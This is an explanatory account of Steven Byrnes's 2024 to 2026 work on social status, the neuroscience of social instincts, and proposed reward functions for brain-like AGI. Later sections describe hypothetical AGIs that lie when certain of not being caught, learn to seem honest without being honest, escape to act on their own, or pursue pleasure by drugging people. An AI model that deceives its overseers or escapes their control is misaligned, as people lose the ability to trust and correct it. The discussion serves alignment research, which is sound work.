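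In February 2024 Byrnes read more about status, and in March he published two posts with a different account of it. *Social status part 1/2* (Byrnes, 2024) starts from small everyday negotiations, such as where to have dinner or whose turn it is to speak. One person may mostly lead, getting their own way, while the other mostly follows. *Social status part 2/2* (Byrnes, 2024) adopts another blogger's definition of status as a shared, unspoken understanding of how much someone can lead without getting pushback.

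This definition deals with the objections much better. Someone who dislikes Obama can still recognize that people let him lead, and a couch cannot lead anyone. The definition also allows for many reasons to follow someone. A tourist follows a guide who knows the country, a fan follows a singer she adores, and a nervous worker lets a colleague decide how to move an expensive machine so that the colleague gets the blame if it breaks. Others follow out of fear, which Byrnes had set aside in December as a matter of "dominance" rather than status.

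He also concluded that people probably have no innate drive to lead. Leading is useful whatever a person wants, so people can learn to seek it. He suspected that two innate drives also make people want to lead, one to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared.

Byrnes then rewrote the fourth post and marked the original as deprecated. In the replacement, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* (Byrnes, 2024), published on 11 June, he wrote that the first version had a good core idea but that he had been "pretty confused about social status and prestige". He kept the idea that people assign valence to one another and most of his case for an innate drive.

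| | December 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| What status is | What people believe others feel about someone | How much someone can lead without pushback |
| Proposed innate drive | A drive for status | A drive to feel liked or admired, which is only one part of status-seeking |
| Whose opinion matters | Byrnes suspected that it matters more if you like the person, but left this out of his formula | The reward grows with how much you like the person |
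| Fear | Outside the theory | Possibly the basis of a second drive |

The new version made it easier to say what the drive would do in an AGI. Byrnes was terrified by the prospect of an AGI with the full range of human status-seeking. But he thought the wish to be liked might be a major reason people follow social norms, so giving an AGI that drive alone could be useful. He had no strong opinion yet, and wanted a more complete list of human social drives before deciding which, if any, to give an AGI.

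The neuroscience was still missing, and in the comments on *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes tried out one way to fill the gap. Suppose you are lying in bed and think that Zoe would be proud of what you did this morning. He suggested that this is two thoughts within a fraction of a second. The first is about Zoe, so your attention points away from your body. The second simulates Zoe's feelings about you, so your attention points back at your body. A cell group in the hypothalamus or brainstem could detect that shift, together with a signal that a person is involved, and could then combine the valences of the two thoughts to set the reward.

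This answers the objection in principle, because the cell group would need only a few simple signals and no information about who Zoe is. But Byrnes was not at all confident in the idea and saw no easy way to test it. Scientists have almost no data on the human hypothalamus, brain scans are too slow to separate the two thoughts, and rats might not have the drive.

By June 2026 Byrnes had struck out or corrected so much of the replacement, too, that he advised people not to read it. Among other changes, he now thought the reward depends on how important Tom seems to you rather than how much you like him, though it still matters whether you see him as a friend or an enemy. But he was more confident than ever that an innate drive lies behind the wish to be liked.

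### Plans for 2024

No general research plan by Byrnes for 2024 is known, only narrower intentions he stated around the turn of the year. In a note added to *Valence & Social Status* in January 2024, he wrote that the post was at best a small piece of the puzzle and that he was working on a longer and better one about status in general. He followed through with the two posts in March. He had also promised a detailed model of the drive "in the near future", but did not publish a candidate circuit until November 2024.

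## What became of the work from 2024 to 2026

Byrnes described the promised circuit on 22 November 2024, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024). He had been looking for the source of the wish to be liked, and was surprised that the circuit would also produce compassion and spite. He had dropped his earlier guess that the brain recognizes thoughts about other people's feelings by tracking where attention points, and in a footnote he called his April 2024 post on that idea "wrong".

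### How an innate circuit could detect feelings

A circuit for compassion has to detect, from unlabeled patterns in the cortex, whether you are thinking about a person and how that person seems to feel.

To explain how the brain detects a person, Byrnes starts with crude innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. He proposes that they all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). The detectors work only when someone is nearby, but a predictor in the Learning Subsystem can learn which thoughts tend to come with the flag and then switch it on by itself. In the same way, someone who is afraid of spiders gets nervous on hearing that one is behind her.

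But the predictor has to learn from the right thoughts. Suppose you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. If your brain linked its alarm to whatever you were thinking about, Taylor Swift would start to make you nervous. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider and letting the predictor learn only while you are attending to what you see.

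He uses the same kind of control over attention to explain how the brain detects what another person feels. When you pay attention to your own body, the part of your cortex that models feelings has to match your body's signals. During those times, another predictor learns to translate the cortex's patterns into signals with a fixed meaning, such as pleasure or pain. When you notice Zoe, the flag briefly turns your attention away from your body, and your model of feelings settles on whatever best fits your other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she looks pleased, the predictor sends the signal for pleasure, which it learned from your own pleasure. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat the pleasure as hers.

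This is the transient empathetic simulation that Byrnes had been trying to explain for years. It lasts a fraction of a second, and he warns that even "simulation" may be too strong a word, because it requires only a learned association between Zoe and a feeling. It also works only for feelings. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your Steering Subsystem can't use that thought, because it has no innate signal for saxophones.

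### From a thought to a reward

The circuit needs two more signals to turn Zoe's pleasure into a reward for you. One indicates whether you regard her as a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief jump in physiological arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake when you deal with her. Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams, but a simplified version would be:

reward = friend or enemy × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

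With invented numbers, the same rule gives very different results:

| Situation | Friend (+1) or enemy (−1) | Importance | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your boss is pleased | +1 | 3 | +2 | +6 |
| Your neighbor is pleased | +1 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Your neighbor is in pain | +1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Your rival is pleased | −1 | 3 | +2 | −6 |
| Your rival is in pain | −1 | 3 | −2 | +6 |

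Suppose your boss, Zoe, finishes reading your report, looks you in the eye and smiles. Your brainstem detects the eye contact and switches on the flag. Your attention goes to Zoe, your model of feelings settles on pleasure, and the predictor sends this to the Steering Subsystem. Since you regard her as a friend and her opinion matters to you, you get a large reward. The thought of writing another good report becomes more appealing.

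This case also shows where the wish to be liked could come from. When someone makes eye contact with you, turns to face you or says "hey" to get your attention, that person is almost always thinking about you. If the circuit is most active at these moments, you will mostly get rewards when people are pleased with you, rather than pleased in general. Because of this timing, the circuit doesn't need to recognize the thought "Tom is pleased with me", which one reader had said no innate circuit could do.

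The account can also explain your reaction to Jun's news that Xiu thinks you are cute. If you have learned that Xiu matters to you and Fang doesn't, the thought of Xiu will produce more arousal and therefore a larger reward. Byrnes gives the example of his nine-year-old, who craved his parents' admiration "like a drug" but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolized him.

In Byrnes's experience, compassionate people often aren't especially eager for admiration, even though his theory says one circuit produces both drives. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit in each person. Someone who barely notices a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want admiration. He suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, reacting readily to people in the distance but avoiding eye contact because it overwhelms them. This would leave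 them with a weak wish to be liked and fairly typical compassion. He also predicts that thrill-seekers and others whose arousal is usually low will tend to care more about status relative to compassion. He hasn't checked this, but researchers could test it without identifying specific neurons, which much of the theory would require.

### What the neuroscience supports

The parts of the theory have much better support than the way Byrnes combines them. The abstract of the preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (third version, 27 May 2026), cites research on innate visual detectors in the brainstem, learning in the amygdala, and the brainstem's influence on attention and learning. The timing is also plausible, because the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons that Byrnes considers the brain's main control for arousal, can change its activity within half a second.

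The central step is the conjecture that noticing a person briefly turns your attention away from your own body. Byrnes has no measurement showing this. He argues that people rarely notice such short gaps in attention, which would explain why the idea sounds unfamiliar but also means that you can't test it by introspection. He doesn't know where the flag or the neurons for friend and enemy are, though he guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, an area with many cell groups involved in social behavior.

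Experiments on rats fit the theory but do little to confirm it. In one, rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat. In another, rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly toward. Byrnes acknowledged that both results might have a simpler explanation, which is that rats find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats will make an effort to hurt a rat they dislike.

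He suggested that researchers first locate the innate face detector and then look for the flag in each group of neurons that receives signals from it. A complete map of a mouse's neural connections would also help, and he thinks one is possible within years rather than decades.

Byrnes said his confidence falls as the post goes on. He considers the background and the innate detectors "rock-solid", feels good about the account of attention, and calls his accounts of specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". But the background includes the disputed claim that the cortex starts without concepts.

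### The turn from neuroscience to alignment

Byrnes called 2024 "a banner year" in that year's edition of *My AGI safety research*. He partly credited his late-2023 guess about the wish to be liked. After the posts on status, he spent the rest of 2024 looking for a mechanism. Many of his leads produced nothing, but one became *Intuitive Self-Models*, a series of eight posts.

He then put the neuroscience on hold to work out what his new picture of social instincts meant for an AGI's reward function, its training environment and the tests developers should run. He expected to return to the brain once he knew which details mattered for safety. This was a sensible time to pause, because the theory was already specific enough to use and many of the remaining questions about the circuit depended on experiments he couldn't do himself.

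A year later he was still "inordinately proud" of the sketch, and felt he was now filling in gaps rather than facing a complete mystery. But applying it was slow, and in retrospect he compared 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He can check his ideas against plenty of neuroscience data, but nobody can run experiments on a brain-like AGI that doesn't exist.

His clearest progress on social instincts that year was to divide the circuit's output into four rewards. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes what each one makes people want:

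| | Whatever the other person is thinking about | When the other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward:** you want your friends to be happy | **Approval Reward:** you want your friends to think well of you |
| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward:** you want your enemies to suffer | **Provocation Reward:** you want to pick fights with your enemies |

Approval Reward has the widest effects. It makes you want praise from people who are present. It also makes it rewarding to imagine that someone you admire (possibly a cartoon character) would approve of what you are doing, even if they will never find out. Byrnes thinks this is how people come to take pride in being honest or helpful.

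At the end of 2025, Byrnes worried most that copying these rewards might produce good behavior only under human conditions. People think at human speed, live among others and rarely have enough power to ignore everyone else. An AGI might need the same conditions for as long as it runs, not only during training. Byrnes doubts that developers could provide them, and he expects one superintelligence to become far more powerful than anyone who might restrain it.

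### The July 2026 notes

Byrnes took up that worry in the notes, which he published on 8 July 2026 after four months of work on how to apply his theory to AGI. He imagines that a research group has built a brain-like AGI that is callously indifferent to people, and its programmers have asked him what reward function to use instead. In this scenario, other groups will build one within a year or two at most, and attempts to stop AI development have already failed. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, but he wants to find the least hopeless plan.

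Byrnes would give the AGI versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two rewards directed at enemies. Sympathy Reward would be dangerous on its own, because an AGI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AGI proud of following norms and respecting what people want.

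The balance between them is unsolved. Byrnes argues that there should be a useful range between a Sympathy Reward so strong that it overwhelms everything else and one so weak that it does nothing. That is plausible, but an AGI in that range would not necessarily be safe. Developers would also have to find the range before a mistake became irreversible.

### Pride and power

Much of *Notes on technical alignment* consists of arguments between an optimist and a pessimist, both voiced by Byrnes. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence, the pessimist argues, could be practically certain that nobody would catch it, so nothing would stop it from lying.

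The optimist replies that this is really about self-image, not getting caught. Byrnes dreads being exposed in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right, because he wants to see himself as honest and correct. Byrnes concluded that motives of this kind can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. His evidence is mostly introspection, and no human has ever had the kind of power he is worried about.

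Byrnes describes two ways pride can develop, using a man named Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may admire people who love wine and want them to admire him. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes calls these paths "person-first" and "desire-first".

Byrnes prefers the desire-first path for AGI. If an AGI mainly wants a particular person's approval, it may learn to seem honest, which he thinks is easier to learn than being honest. If it instead has an innate dislike of confusion and enjoys understanding things, it may come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He believes something like this happened to him. He admits that part of the appeal may be that the AGI would resemble him, and he is still unsure how the mechanism works. This gap is serious because the plan relies on that mechanism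 to turn curiosity, which any capable AGI would have some use for, into honesty toward people.

### A truth-seeking AGI

Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. Its job would be to work out how people could protect themselves from a dangerous superintelligence, and to discuss the options with them. He rejects safer-sounding jobs such as curing cancer because they would not stop the next group from building an AGI that escapes. He thinks an obedient assistant would be no better, because it might tell people what they wanted to hear.

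This is his favorite plan, although he wrote, "I hate it and expect it to fail". Even if the AGI is honest and right, people may not believe it, especially if it recommends something drastic. It could earn trust by making good forecasts or solving problems in mathematics. Making it more persuasive would also help, but an AGI that could persuade people of anything would be much more dangerous if its motives were wrong.

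To build it, programmers would have to find the AGI's concepts of human emotions and label them for the reward function to use. Byrnes leans toward doing this by studying the AGI's internal patterns, which shares one of the difficulties of the mediocre plan. The AGI could learn Sympathy Reward partly from watching videos, but Approval Reward would require live conversations with people who could judge it. Programmers could use ordinary video classifiers to decide whose approval counts.

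They would also have to decide whose feelings count. Byrnes would tune the AGI to care about people rather than animals, and expects it to treat animals well to the extent that people want this. He thinks people generally do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. This would protect animals only weakly, given how people treat the ones they farm.

Two related dilemmas remain. The first, which Byrnes had described in 2025, is the risk of updating the AGI's desires either too much or too little. The second is whether to fix some values permanently, such as the belief that torture is bad. Fixed values could prevent moral progress and might stop working as the world changes, but without any, programmers can't predict what the AGI will eventually want.

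One reader suggested that an AGI could predict where changes to its own values would lead and refuse those that would lead to torture, without having to preserve every detail of its current values. This would help against changes the AGI can foresee, but it assumes the AGI already understands torture well enough to recognize the danger.

### Objections from readers

Another reader doubted that truth-seeking people are really motivated by truth. There are endless things to investigate or disagree about, and the reader suspected that people choose among them by unconsciously calculating status. If so, an AGI without a desire for status would need some other way to choose.

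Byrnes replied that status is too abstract for the genome to specify as a goal. In his theory, pride and the desire for status both come from Approval Reward, and neither is a disguised form of the other. He would also give the AGI some concern for the future, which could guide its choice of problems. People sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them, which shows that pride can outweigh the desire for status, but not that it usually does in the people Byrnes wants to imitate. If their honesty depends on an audience that can detect dishonesty, the worry about power still applies.

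A third reader instead favored an approach based on William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley's proposal to make AIs averse to risk. Such an AI would prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could pay it to do useful work even if its other goals were bad.

Byrnes answered that this fails when the AI's task is to stop someone else's dangerous superintelligence. The AI would be at risk too, and might be more likely to survive by escaping and dealing with the threat itself than by giving people honest advice. A promise to pay it later would mean little if everyone might be dead by then. The reader replied that companies could cheaply train almost all AIs to be risk-averse, so the threat need not arise. But that would require every group capable of building a dangerous AI to cooperate, and Byrnes's scenario assumes that at least one won't.

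Byrnes published his next annual review, *My AGI safety research*, on 4 December 2026. He reused the previous year's account of the danger, with minor updates, and wrote that his main concern had not changed since 2019. Above it he placed a joke adapted from the sitcom *The Good Place*, in which a character hears that he can have a mythical animal and asks for a "robustly positive AI x-risk intervention", meaning an action that reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe and is sure to do more good than harm.
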